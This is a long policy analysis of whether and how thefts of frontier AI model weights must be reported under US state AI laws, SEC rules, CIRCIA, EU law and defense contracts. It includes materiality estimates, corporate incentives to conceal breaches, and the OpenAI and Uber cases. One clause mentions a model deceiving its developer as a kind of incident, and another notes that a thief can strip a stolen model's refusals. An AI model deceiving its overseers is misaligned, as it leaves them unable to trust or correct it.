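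Statistical agencies often withhold figures based on only a few cases to avoid identifying anyone. Here that would mean withholding almost everything, because even two thefts of frontier weights in a year would be extraordinary. A better approach is to describe the method of attack without naming the model. For example, a summary could explain that an intruder used a stolen administrator password and that nobody noticed for nine days. That description could fit almost any developer, and every security team could learn from it.

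A well-informed competitor could therefore often work out which company an incident involved, but ordinary customers probably couldn't. CalMatters points out that the public won't learn from California's summary which models pose the threats.

### How much should be secret

The California Legislature justified the records exemption by finding that a report "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident" if it became public. For stolen weights, this is a good reason in the first days or weeks, when the security flaw may still be open and other thieves could use it. If the police are close to finding the copy, an announcement would also alert the thief, who could then move it or wipe the evidence.

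Trade secrets are a weaker reason to keep a report confidential. A report doesn't have to describe how the model works, and if a thief has the weights, the developer has already lost its most valuable secret.

Hackers could steal the reports. In January 2024 intruders broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans. CISA found no evidence that the intruders had copied anything, but it warned the plants that they might have. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of the Commerce secretary, whose department would receive reports under the FRONTIER Act. This risk is a good reason to keep few copies of the reports, but it doesn't justify permanently hiding a theft of model weights from the public.

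Publicity would also make developers more accountable. Large developers must publish how they protect their unreleased weights, but outsiders can't judge those promises without hearing about failures. Companies rarely volunteer this information. CalMatters cites a Stanford group's finding that only three of 13 AI companies regularly report incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favors light regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes this quickly. Under the three state laws, the public gets the least transparency on incident reports.

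Legislators also need the facts, because they can hardly decide whether to remove the injury condition if the offices that know about thefts don't share the reports. Letting a few committee members read the reports in a secure room would inform legislators without making them public.

Aviation offers a partial model. *AI incident reporting*, a regulatory review on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a system in which pilots and other aviation workers confidentially report safety problems to NASA, which isn't their regulator. The system then sends out notices about what went wrong. The review credits it with a large fall in deaths, though other safety improvements surely contributed. Anonymity works in aviation because there are many thousands of possible reporters, whereas frontier AI has only a handful. But the AI offices could still publish the lessons from an incident without naming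 the reporter.

Wei and Heim's framework for designing AI incident reporting lists the policy goal as one design choice, alongside who receives the reports and whether reporters stay anonymous. Reporting stolen weights serves more than one goal, and these goals arise at different times. Catching the thief and fixing the flaw require secrecy at first, and the public disclosure needed to judge the developer's security can usually wait.

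The state laws don't make this distinction, because their exemptions have no end date. A better rule would require a public account of the theft, including the developer's name, six months after the developer discovered it. The police could ask for more time, and the developer could leave out any flaw it hadn't fixed. Other criminals might still learn from the announcement that a stolen copy is available. That risk seems acceptable for most models, but an official should be able to withhold the developer's name if the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

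Customers need to hear much sooner if an intruder has altered the weights. A hospital that uses a tampered model to check drug doses should stop using it at once, and keeping the tampering secret would endanger its patients. The developer can tell the hospital that the model is unsafe without explaining how the intruder got in.

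## How general breach-reporting law applies to stolen weights

General breach-reporting laws predate legislation on frontier models. They protect shareholders, personal data, infrastructure or military information, so they cover stolen weights only when the theft also affects one of those interests. If a thief copies the weights of a developer's best model but takes no personal data, interrupts no service and injures nobody, the three state AI laws don't require a report. The last column of the table shows whether each general law would.

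| Regime | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Does copying the weights trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A material cybersecurity incident at a listed company | Four business days after the company decides it is material | The public | Yes, if material |
| CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident at a covered company | 72 hours from reasonable belief | CISA | Not yet in force; probably yes for large developers as proposed |
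| State breach laws | Someone acquires residents' personal information | 30 days in California and New York | The people affected, and often state officials | No |
| Pentagon contracts | An incident affecting defense information or the systems that hold it | 72 hours from discovery | Department of Defense | Only if the theft touches defense work |
| NIS2 | A significant incident at a company in a listed sector | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | National cybersecurity authority | Probably, if the developer counts as a cloud provider |
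| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours from awareness | Data protection authority | Only if the weights contain personal data |
| Cyber Resilience Act | An exploited flaw in a product, or a severe incident affecting its security | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Usually no |

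### Listed companies and Form 8-K

Companies listed in the United States file Form 8-K to notify the public of important events between their regular reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, added Item 1.05 on cybersecurity to the form in July 2023. Banking associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind that item.

As adopted, the item covers any "unauthorized occurrence" on a company's information systems that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information on them, which clearly includes copying the weights. The definition includes systems that the company uses but doesn't own, so a theft from a cloud host also counts as an incident for the developer. The definition has no compute threshold, so it also covers a model stolen halfway through training.

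The company must decide whether the incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. If it is, the company then has four business days to file. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said that a company may know enough to decide before finishing its investigation, for example if an intruder has reached what the company considers its "crown jewels". A frontier developer would struggle to argue that its best model's weights don't fit that description. The filing must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company. If some of this is still unknown, the company must file an amendment later, which none of the American AI laws requires.

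Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have been publicly listed for years. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October, and the shares were due to begin trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, reported that OpenAI had filed a confidential registration statement. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, as another candidate to go public this year. A company that has only filed a confidential draft doesn't yet have to file 8-K notices with the SEC, but it would have to disclose a material theft in its prospectus before selling shares.

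Anthropic's prospectus describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft, according to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026). It also discloses that the company postponed the initial training of a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Because Anthropic told investors that protecting the weights was worth this delay, it would struggle to argue that a theft of the weights was unimportant.

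These warnings can also create a duty to disclose. In October 2024 the technology company Unisys paid a $4 million penalty after the SEC found that it had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk although it knew that intruders had already taken gigabytes of its data. A developer risks a similar penalty if its next quarterly or annual report warns investors that someone "could" steal its weights when it knows that someone already has.

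### A worked example of materiality

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both how likely it is and how large it would be. The second test suits stolen weights because most of the damage depends on what the thief does later.

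Suppose a listed developer has annual revenue of $68 billion, $40 billion of it from its best model. The total is roughly four times the $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz (2026) gives for Anthropic's third quarter in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He also gives an adjusted operating margin of 11%. At that margin, the developer would make an operating profit of about $7.5 billion a year.

Suppose an intruder copies a company's model, and investigators, lawyers and replacement systems cost $200 million, or 2.7% of the company's annual operating profit. The SEC's accounting staff accept 5% as a starting point for judging whether an error in a company's accounts is material, though they warn against relying on the figure alone. By that measure, the direct cost looks immaterial.

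The larger question is how many customers the developer will lose. The probabilities and losses below are invented, but a finance department would have to estimate both.

| What the thief does | Chance | Sales lost over a year | Chance multiplied by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the copy private | 70% | None | None |
| Sells cheap access to it | 20% | $4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Publishes it | 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion |

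The expected loss of sales is $1.8 billion. The loss of profit is smaller, because the developer saves the cost of running the model for those customers. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after such costs, was about 44% in the second quarter. At that margin, the developer loses about $0.8 billion of profit. Adding the direct cost brings the total to about $1 billion, or 13% of annual operating profit, which is clearly material.

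The result depends heavily on how long the model would have stayed valuable. If the developer releases a much better model after three months and the stolen copy then stops reducing its sales, the total falls to about $0.4 billion, or a little over 5%. For a model the developer retired two years ago, the total would be close to zero.

The result also depends on who the thief is. If the developer is certain that a foreign intelligence service took the weights and will keep them to itself, the calculation includes only the direct cost of 2.7%. This kind of theft may be the most dangerous to the public, even though it appears to matter least to shareholders.

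But this calculation omits harms that the SEC expects companies to consider, including damage to their reputation, customer relationships and competitive position, as well as possible lawsuits and investigations. A foreign government might pass the weights to its own companies. Investors who value a developer at hundreds of billions of dollars are mostly paying for future profits that depend on its technical lead, and they would want to know that a rival power has its best model. A 10% chance of losing $10 billion in sales could also matter to a shareholder, even if the expected loss were small. For a company that sells little besides its models, the theft of the best one is therefore almost certainly material, whoever took it.

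A large, diversified company has a better case for not reporting a theft. Alphabet earns more than $100 billion a year in operating profit, so a $1 billion loss would be less than 1% of it. The theft of its best Gemini model would probably still be material because of what it would imply about Google's competitive position and security. The theft of an experimental model that Google never meant to sell might not be material, even if the model was unusually good at designing pathogens.

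### When investors would hear about it

In the February 2027 example, forensic staff confirmed the break-in on 9 February but didn't prove until 9 March that the intruder had copied the weights. The SEC's comment about crown jewels suggests that the developer shouldn't wait until March to decide whether the incident is material. If its executives decide on Wednesday 17 February that it is, the filing is due on Tuesday 23 February. California's report would be due a day later if the injury condition didn't exist.

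Unlike a report under the AI laws, the filing is public, so the thief can read it. The company may leave out technical details that would hamper its response, but it must disclose the incident. It can delay the filing only if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last up to 30 days, with an extension of up to 30 more and, in extraordinary national-security cases, a final extension of up to 60. In the example, the latest filing date would then be 23 June, unless the SEC granted a further exemption.

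Under the Justice Department's guidelines, the case for a delay depends on the danger of disclosing the incident rather than the danger of the incident itself. A stolen model that could help build a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not investors know about it, so its capabilities alone wouldn't justify a delay. A developer would have a stronger case if the FBI had located the server holding the copy and the announcement would warn the thief. AT&T obtained delays in 2024 before disclosing the theft of records of calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers. Companies make these requests through the FBI, so a developer that wants a delay has to tell the government about the theft.

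A company that decides the theft is immaterial, or hasn't decided yet, can announce it voluntarily under Item 8.01, the heading for other events.

### Critical infrastructure and CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA, could do more than any other general law to get early reports of weight theft to the federal government, but it isn't yet enforceable against companies. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, proposed detailed rules in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finalize them. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still under review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

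Once the rule takes effect, a covered company will have to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The ransom deadline would apply if a developer paid a thief not to publish its weights.

It isn't settled whether AI developers will be covered. The 2024 proposal doesn't name them, but it would cover companies larger than a small business in any of sixteen critical infrastructure sectors. One of these is information technology, which the government defines broadly enough to include a large developer. The proposal would also cover companies of any size that knowingly supply information technology to the federal government, as several frontier developers do.

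Either route could change. CISA asked whether a company should be covered solely because of its size and whether to add specific criteria for cloud providers, according to PolicyRisk's *CISA Hosts Cyber Snitch Sessions for Infra Bigwigs*. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, suggest that the agency's June town halls offer clues about the final text. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* points out that the draft isn't public, so nobody outside the government knows how much CISA has changed the rule. If CISA keeps only the criteria for particular sectors, a developer with no federal customers might not have to report.

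Two parts of the proposal's definition of an incident fit stolen weights fairly well, and neither requires an injury. The first is a "substantial loss of confidentiality" of a company's information system, which should cover the copying of the company's most valuable file. The second is unauthorized access to nonpublic information through a compromised cloud provider or other hosting company. This would cover a theft from a cloud host even if the developer disputed that the loss was substantial.

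CIRCIA would also fill some gaps in the AI laws. A company that reports an incident must preserve the relevant data, and CISA can demand information, by subpoena if necessary, from a company it believes has failed to report. CISA must also share reports with other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours, so a report of stolen weights should reach investigators quickly. None of the three state offices that receive AI incident reports has an equivalent duty.

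A developer can voluntarily report a theft to CISA. According to Mascellino, the agency published a new form on 9 November that has a question about insider involvement and uses a standard vocabulary for the intruder's methods. The state AI laws don't require these details. A federal program can protect these voluntary reports from public disclosure.

### Personal information and defense work

Every American state requires companies to tell residents when someone acquires certain personal information about them. In California, this includes a name combined with a Social Security number, a bank account number and its password, or medical information. A company there must notify the people affected within 30 days of discovering the breach, and must send the attorney general a copy of the notice if it notifies more than 500 residents.

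The theft of model weights would almost never count as a breach of personal information under state breach-reporting laws. Legislatures wrote these laws for databases, and a company can't easily work out whose details a model has memorized. Someone might eventually extract a real person's name and Social Security number from the weights, but a regulator would need an unusually clear example before it could insist that the theft was such a breach.

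The server in the February example also held training data. If the intruder took files containing patients' names and diagnoses along with the weights, the developer would have to write to those patients, but the letters wouldn't have to mention the model.

Defense contracts cover a few models better. A standard Pentagon clause, long numbered DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovery if it affects covered defense information or a system that holds it. Contractors must also preserve images of the affected systems for 90 days and let the department examine them if it asks. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

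A general model trained for the public isn't defense information merely because the military buys access to it, and the clause doesn't apply to purchases of purely off-the-shelf products. The clause could well cover a version trained further on controlled military documents. It could also cover the theft of ordinary weights from a server that stores such documents, because it applies to incidents that affect either the system or the information. If the weights were on a classified network, separate rules would require contractors with security clearances to report promptly.

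Civilian agencies may soon have a similar rule. In *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish*, Starks (2026) reported in October that coming regulations would give contractors 72 hours to report breaches involving "controlled unclassified information", the government's term for sensitive material that isn't classified. The duty would then cover many more companies, but it would still protect the government's information rather than the developer's.

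American export controls mainly restrict what a company sends abroad or shows to foreign nationals, and a company hasn't chosen to send anything when a foreign government steals its model. Anthropic's prospectus warns that these rules may cover its models, but companies generally disclose their own violations to the Commerce Department voluntarily. Zhou notes that Anthropic has done so for lapses in its own compliance, not for a theft.

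### Trade secrets under NIS2

The NIS2 directive, Europe's broadest cybersecurity law, comes close to covering weight theft directly. It requires medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors to report "significant" incidents. An incident can be significant if it is capable of causing severe financial loss or considerable damage to others, even if it has not yet done so. The company must send a warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notice.

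AI developers aren't listed as a sector, but cloud providers, search engines and social networks are. For these businesses, a Commission regulation of October 2024 sets more precise criteria for which incidents must be reported. One is that the incident has caused, or could cause, the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets. Secret weights are a clear example of a trade secret, so a covered company that lost them would have to report within 24 hours, four days before the Code of Practice's deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach.

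Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud services in Europe. A developer such as Anthropic might also count as a cloud provider because customers reach its models over the internet, but this is less certain. NIS2 defines cloud computing as remote, on-demand access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources, and its preamble includes software that a provider runs for its customers. A model that thousands of companies call through an interface seems to fit this definition. A developer could argue that it sells answers rather than computing resources, and a national authority might agree.

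The trade-secret criterion is also limited to the secrets of "the relevant entity". Large technology groups often sell cloud services through an Irish or Luxembourg subsidiary while the American parent owns the weights, so the parent's loss might fall outside the criterion. If Anthropic's weights were stolen from Amazon's servers, they wouldn't be Amazon's trade secret either, though Amazon would probably have to report the theft under a separate criterion on malicious access to data in a cloud service.

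For information to be a trade secret, its owner must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that left its weights on an open server could therefore argue that they were not a trade secret. Accepting this argument would reward carelessness, so the authority should consider the company's precautions as a whole rather than only the mistake that allowed the theft.

### Whether weights are personal data

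The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a company 72 hours to report a personal data breach to a data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person, which covers much more than the lists of data types in American breach laws. If a model can state a private individual's phone number, its weights may contain personal data.

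European authorities haven't always agreed on whether model weights contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a large language model doesn't store personal data, because its weights represent relationships between word fragments, not records about people. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious that December, saying a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, either directly or through queries, is insignificant.

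The Board's approach suits theft better because it accounts for what someone could do with the file. A public chatbot may refuse to reveal phone numbers, but a thief can remove the refusals and try millions of prompts. If only such refusals keep a model from revealing personal data, its developer should therefore assume that the stolen copy contains that data.

Even then, the developer doesn't have to report if harm to individuals is unlikely. A spy who wants the model for hacking probably won't search it for phone numbers, and most of what a model has memorized comes from public websites. The case for reporting is strongest when a hospital or bank has trained the model on its own patients' or customers' records. If a general model was trained mainly on public text, its developer could reasonably conclude that it doesn't have to report the theft, though the GDPR would still require it to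 keep an internal record of any personal data breach.

### Products and the proposed European portal

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in Europe. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their product that someone is actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects the product's security. They must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72.

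Copying the weights doesn't normally make an AI product less secure for its users, so the theft alone wouldn't trigger the duty, but tampering could. If an intruder altered the weights behind a coding assistant so that it inserted malicious code into customers' software, that would meet the act's definition of a severe incident, provided the assistant was a covered product. An app that people install on their computers is covered, along with the remote processing it needs to work, but many services that run entirely in a web browser are not.

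The act may help other developers more than the victim. If the thief got in through an unknown flaw in remote-access software, the software's maker must report the flaw once it learns that someone is exploiting it. This would partly make up for the fact that the American AI laws don't require developers to warn their rivals. But the maker can report only what it knows, so the victim would have to tell it about the break-in.

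A developer could have to report one theft to a different authority under each of NIS2, the GDPR and the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single reporting portal as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run the portal, and companies would use it to meet their reporting duties under NIS2, the GDPR and several other laws. The amendments that delayed parts of the AI Act came from a companion proposal and don't create the portal.

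Companies can't use the portal yet. The proposal allows 18 months after the law takes effect to set it up, so even if the law had been adopted in the summer of 2026, the portal wouldn't have been available before early 2028. As proposed, the portal also wouldn't cover the reports that model providers send to the AI Office, so a developer would still have to report exfiltration separately under the Code of Practice.

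The same proposal would narrow the GDPR's duty by requiring a report to the authority only if a breach is likely to put people at high risk. It would also extend the deadline to 96 hours. The higher threshold would spare companies many minor reports, but it would also remove most of the remaining chance that a data protection authority learns of a stolen general-purpose model.

### How the AI laws treat overlapping duties

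The duties in California's SB 53 are "cumulative" with those under other laws. A developer that has filed a Form 8-K about a theft that injured someone must therefore still report the theft to Cal OES. A developer that does not have to report a theft to California may still have to file a Form 8-K.

The law lets Cal OES accept a federal reporting scheme in place of California's if it meets conditions in the California Legislature's text. The federal scheme's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and the scheme's purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Neither Item 1.05 nor CIRCIA meets these conditions. Item 1.05 is an SEC rule that protects investors. CIRCIA covers cyberattacks in general, so it would miss incidents such as a model deceiving its developer.

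The FRONTIER Act might qualify, but it would override the state's reporting rules, so Cal OES would have little reason to designate it unless a court struck down the override. SB 53 also lets Cal OES designate a federal "guidance document", which doesn't have to be binding. A developer that chose to follow the guidance would have to declare this to Cal OES, and would then violate California law if it failed to meet the guidance. The federal guidance on control incidents isn't a good candidate in its present form because it leaves out theft by people.

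This power could indirectly remove the injury condition for some developers. If federal guidance required developers to report every weight theft and Cal OES designated that guidance, a developer that had opted in would have to report thefts that California's definition excludes. But developers could avoid the stricter rule by not opting in, or by withdrawing their declaration later.

SB 53 also makes an exception where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If the Pentagon ordered a special version of a model and the contract prohibited disclosing incidents to anyone outside the Pentagon, the developer might not have to tell Cal OES that the model had been stolen, even if someone died as a result. This exception would matter less if Cal OES and the Pentagon had agreed to share reports.

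Under CIRCIA, a company can skip the report to CISA if it sends substantially similar information, on a similar timetable, to another federal agency that has an agreement with CISA. A report to a state office wouldn't count. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, CISA and the Commerce Department should make such an agreement. Otherwise, a developer may have to report the same theft to both agencies within the same 72 hours.

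### Thefts that only general law covers, and thefts that no law covers

General law already covers the most commercially important thefts. If someone copied the best model of a listed developer such as Anthropic, the company would almost certainly have to announce the theft within weeks, even if nobody had been hurt and the three state AI laws didn't require a report. In Europe, a cloud provider whose own weights were stolen would have to tell a national authority within a day. A Pentagon contractor would have to report the theft of a military version of a model within three days.

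Item 1.05 might also cover distillation, which the weights clauses in the AI laws leave out. Its definition of a cybersecurity incident includes a series of related unauthorized occurrences, and a rival that opens thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy a model's abilities arguably causes such a series. The developer could object that it sells the model's answers to anyone who pays, so their confidentiality was never at risk. It would also have to report the campaign only if it judged the campaign to be material, which is harder to conclude when the model's other customers are unaffected.

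The SEC's Item 1.05 probably doesn't cover some leaks from partners, however much they cost the developer. For example, if a listed developer licenses its weights to a university and a student there posts them online, the incident happened on the university's computers, not on systems the developer owns or uses. The developer might still have to tell investors in its next quarterly report. The access test in the FRONTIER Act would cover this leak.

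A private American company could have a frontier model's weights stolen without having to report it to anyone. Suppose a start-up has trained a model above the compute threshold, has no customers in Europe and does no defense work. An engineer copies the weights and sells them to a foreign intelligence service. The start-up has no listed shares, so it doesn't file a Form 8-K. The engineer took no personal information, and nobody has been injured. As of December 2026, the start-up has no duty to report the theft under any of these laws. CIRCIA may eventually require a report if the final rule keeps the size test and the start-up is large enough to meet it.

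## Why a developer may keep a breach quiet

If no law requires a report, the developer decides whether anyone outside the company hears of a theft. Even where a law requires one, officials usually depend on the developer to come forward, because they can rarely detect the theft themselves. A developer has a reason to stay silent if it expects to lose more by reporting.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

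In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology. The public learned of it in July 2024 from The New York Times. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of that story, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), the details came from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so no weights were stolen.

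OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but they did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. Two people familiar with the incident told the Times that the executives kept it quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The two said the executives also saw no threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government.

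Under most breach-notification laws, the first reason would be enough to excuse OpenAI from reporting, but it has little to do with whether the stolen secrets were dangerous. The second depends on knowing who the hacker was, which the FBI was better able to check than OpenAI. Even if the hacker was a private individual, they could have sold the secrets to a government.

The executives may have thought that the secrets could do little harm, a common view at the time. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the Times that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else had it. Developers can no longer say this about their best models. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

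Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling superhuman AI at OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithms. A few weeks after he wrote it, there was a "major security incident", and he sent the memo to some board members. He says the human resources department then gave him a formal warning. When OpenAI fired him in 2024, he says, it told him that this warning was the reason he was being fired and not just warned again.

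OpenAI mainly accused him of leaking a planning document to three outside researchers. He says sharing such documents was normal and that he had removed anything sensitive. The company did not respond when Transformer sought comment for its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. It later told the Times that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

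OpenAI may have had a second serious incident that it has never described in public. The Times treated the forum intrusion as the incident Aschenbrenner had mentioned on the podcast, but that is doubtful. OpenAI said it had dealt with the intrusion and told the board before he joined, whereas his incident happened after he had been there long enough to write the memo. A correction on Patel's transcript also states that an item once linked there was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant.

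### What a report costs

A developer can lose customers if news of a theft gets out, especially banks and hospitals that send it confidential data and may wonder what else the thief reached. A government agency may give its next contract to someone else. Competitors can mention the theft in their sales pitches, and other hackers learn that the company's defenses can fail.

Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that share returns drop when a company's first hack becomes public. The drop is short-lived, but the attack affects the company's policies for up to five years. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), by the accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, describes lawsuits as an almost automatic result of disclosure. Disclosure can also bring official scrutiny. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face,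 California's attorney general opened an investigation and members of Congress demanded records, though Mission Local reports that Congress got little.

A company that stays silent avoids these consequences only if nobody finds out. Otherwise, it faces most of them and may also have to pay a penalty and explain why it hid the theft.

### When silence is cheaper

Suppose the listed developer with $68 billion in annual revenue discovers a theft. The figures in this example are invented, apart from the penalties. Publicly reporting the theft would cost the developer $300 million in lost customers, lawsuits and dealings with regulators. If it stays silent and the theft becomes public anyway, it would face the same $300 million cost, another $150 million because customers trust it less, and any penalty. The comparison leaves out the harm that the thief does with the model because that harm is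 the same either way.

If the chance of discovery is 50% and California's maximum penalty of $1 million applies, staying silent costs a developer about $226 million on average, half of the $451 million it would cost if the breach were discovered. Reporting costs $300 million, about $74 million more. Silence is cheaper on average when the chance of discovery is below 66.5% (300 divided by 451).

A confidential report to a state office should cost much less than a public one. Suppose it costs $30 million in legal work and official questions. If the theft still comes out some other way, the developer also pays the $300 million but avoids the penalty and the extra loss of trust. The break-even chance of the theft coming out is then $30 million divided by the sum of the penalty and the cost of that extra loss of trust.

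| Penalty for silence | Amount | Break-even chance, public report | Break-even chance, confidential report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 66.7% | 20.0% |
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million | 66.5% | 19.9% |
| A tenth of the EU maximum | $204 million | 45.9% | 8.5% |
| FRONTIER Act maximum, one year late | $365 million | 36.8% | 5.8% |
| EU maximum, 3% of turnover | $2.04 billion | 12.0% | 1.4% |

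California's penalty has almost no effect on a company of this size, and the $3 million maximum for later violations in New York and Illinois would have little more effect. Confidentiality matters far more, since it lowers the break-even chance from about two in three to one in five even without a penalty. A listed company benefits less from confidentiality because it must tell investors about a material theft regardless of what it tells the state.

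These penalties apply only if the company had a duty to report. California's duty requires an injury, the FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and the EU's duty depends on whether the theft counts as a serious incident. If a theft has hurt nobody, the first row of the table is the realistic one in all three states. That row also applies to smaller frontier developers, because the states can't penalize them for failing to report.

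Nobody knows the actual chance of discovery, but it is probably low if a spy keeps the copy private. If the chance is 10%, the penalty would have to reach $2.55 billion, about seven years of the FRONTIER Act's maximum daily penalty, to make a public report cheaper than silence. A penalty of $150 million would be enough to make a confidential report cheaper.

The comparison treats the company as a single decision-maker, but the executives who choose silence may have left by the time anyone finds out, leaving their successors to face the consequences. Many companies would obey a clear legal duty even if they expected to lose less by breaking it. The comparison matters most when the duty is unclear or doesn't exist.

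### Evidence from concealed cyberattacks

Companies in other industries seem to hide their worst attacks. In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (2018), Amir, Levi and Livne studied 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted an attack as withheld if an outsider discovered it after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. Companies withheld 47 of the attacks and disclosed 143. Outsiders discovered the other 86, which the companies treated as immaterial.

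The researchers used the fall in share price, adjusted for movements in the whole market, as a measure of the damage.

| | Disclosed attacks | Withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 143 | 47 |
| Share price change around the news | -0.33% | -1.47% |
| Share price change over the following month | -0.72% | -3.56% |
| Average severity, from 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 |
| Average number of analysts following the company | 14.1 | 9.9 |

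Investors' anger at the concealment could explain part of the larger fall, but Amir and colleagues got similar results in a further analysis that allowed for this. The withheld attacks were also worse on the severity index, which is based on the type and amount of data taken, not on investors' reactions. That difference is modest and only weakly significant.

They also estimated how strongly investors must suspect an attack before managers will disclose one. They assumed that losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss managers will admit to. The average loss is 0.72%, so the largest is twice that, or 1.44%. Managers gain nothing by hiding a loss of that size if investors who suspect a hidden attack have already marked the shares down by the same amount. The average hidden attack costs 3.56%, so investors must think there is a 40% chance of one to mark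 the shares down by about 1.44%.

The 40% figure is rough because the 0.72% fall is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The study also can't include attacks that nobody discovered. There may be many of these, since public companies disclosed about 300 attacks in a period when Verizon counted more than 20,000 breaches in the American private sector.

If disclosing an attack cost 0.72% and being caught hiding the same attack cost 3.56%, silence would cost less on average than disclosure whenever the chance of discovery was below 20%. The break-even chance was probably higher, because the withheld attacks were more severe and would have cost more than 0.72% to disclose.

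The evidence is mixed on whether companies keep attacks quiet because they fear lawsuits, which the researchers think is the usual reason. High-tech industries face more lawsuits, but they accounted for 22% of the companies that disclosed attacks and 9% of those that withheld them. This may be because shareholders also sue over concealment, or because high-tech companies find and fix attacks faster, which would be a hopeful sign for AI developers. Companies that withheld attacks had also reported more weaknesses in their financial controls, so poor management may lead to both the weaknesses and the silence.

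Whether a developer reports a breach also depends on how clearly the law requires it to. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were more likely to trade on their knowledge of an attack before disclosing it when disclosure was left to their judgment than when state law clearly required it. This is evidence about insider trading, not directly about reporting, but it suggests that managers take advantage of discretion when they have it.

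### The prosecution of Uber's security chief

In November 2016, hackers emailed Joseph Sullivan, chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber, to demand money for data they had stolen. They had used login keys they found in Uber's private code store to download records on about 57 million users, along with some 600,000 driver's license numbers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating a similar breach from 2014, and Sullivan had testified to the agency under oath ten days before the email arrived.

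After a data breach at Uber, its chief security officer told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin, and the hackers signed nondisclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber treated the payment as part of its bug bounty program, which rewards outside researchers for finding and reporting security flaws.

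Uber's new chief executive discovered the truth in 2017, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. The FTC then withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with Uber and prepared a stricter one. Meanwhile, the hackers had broken into another company, Lynda.com, and tried to extort money from it too. If the police had known about the Uber hack, they might have stopped the hackers before then.

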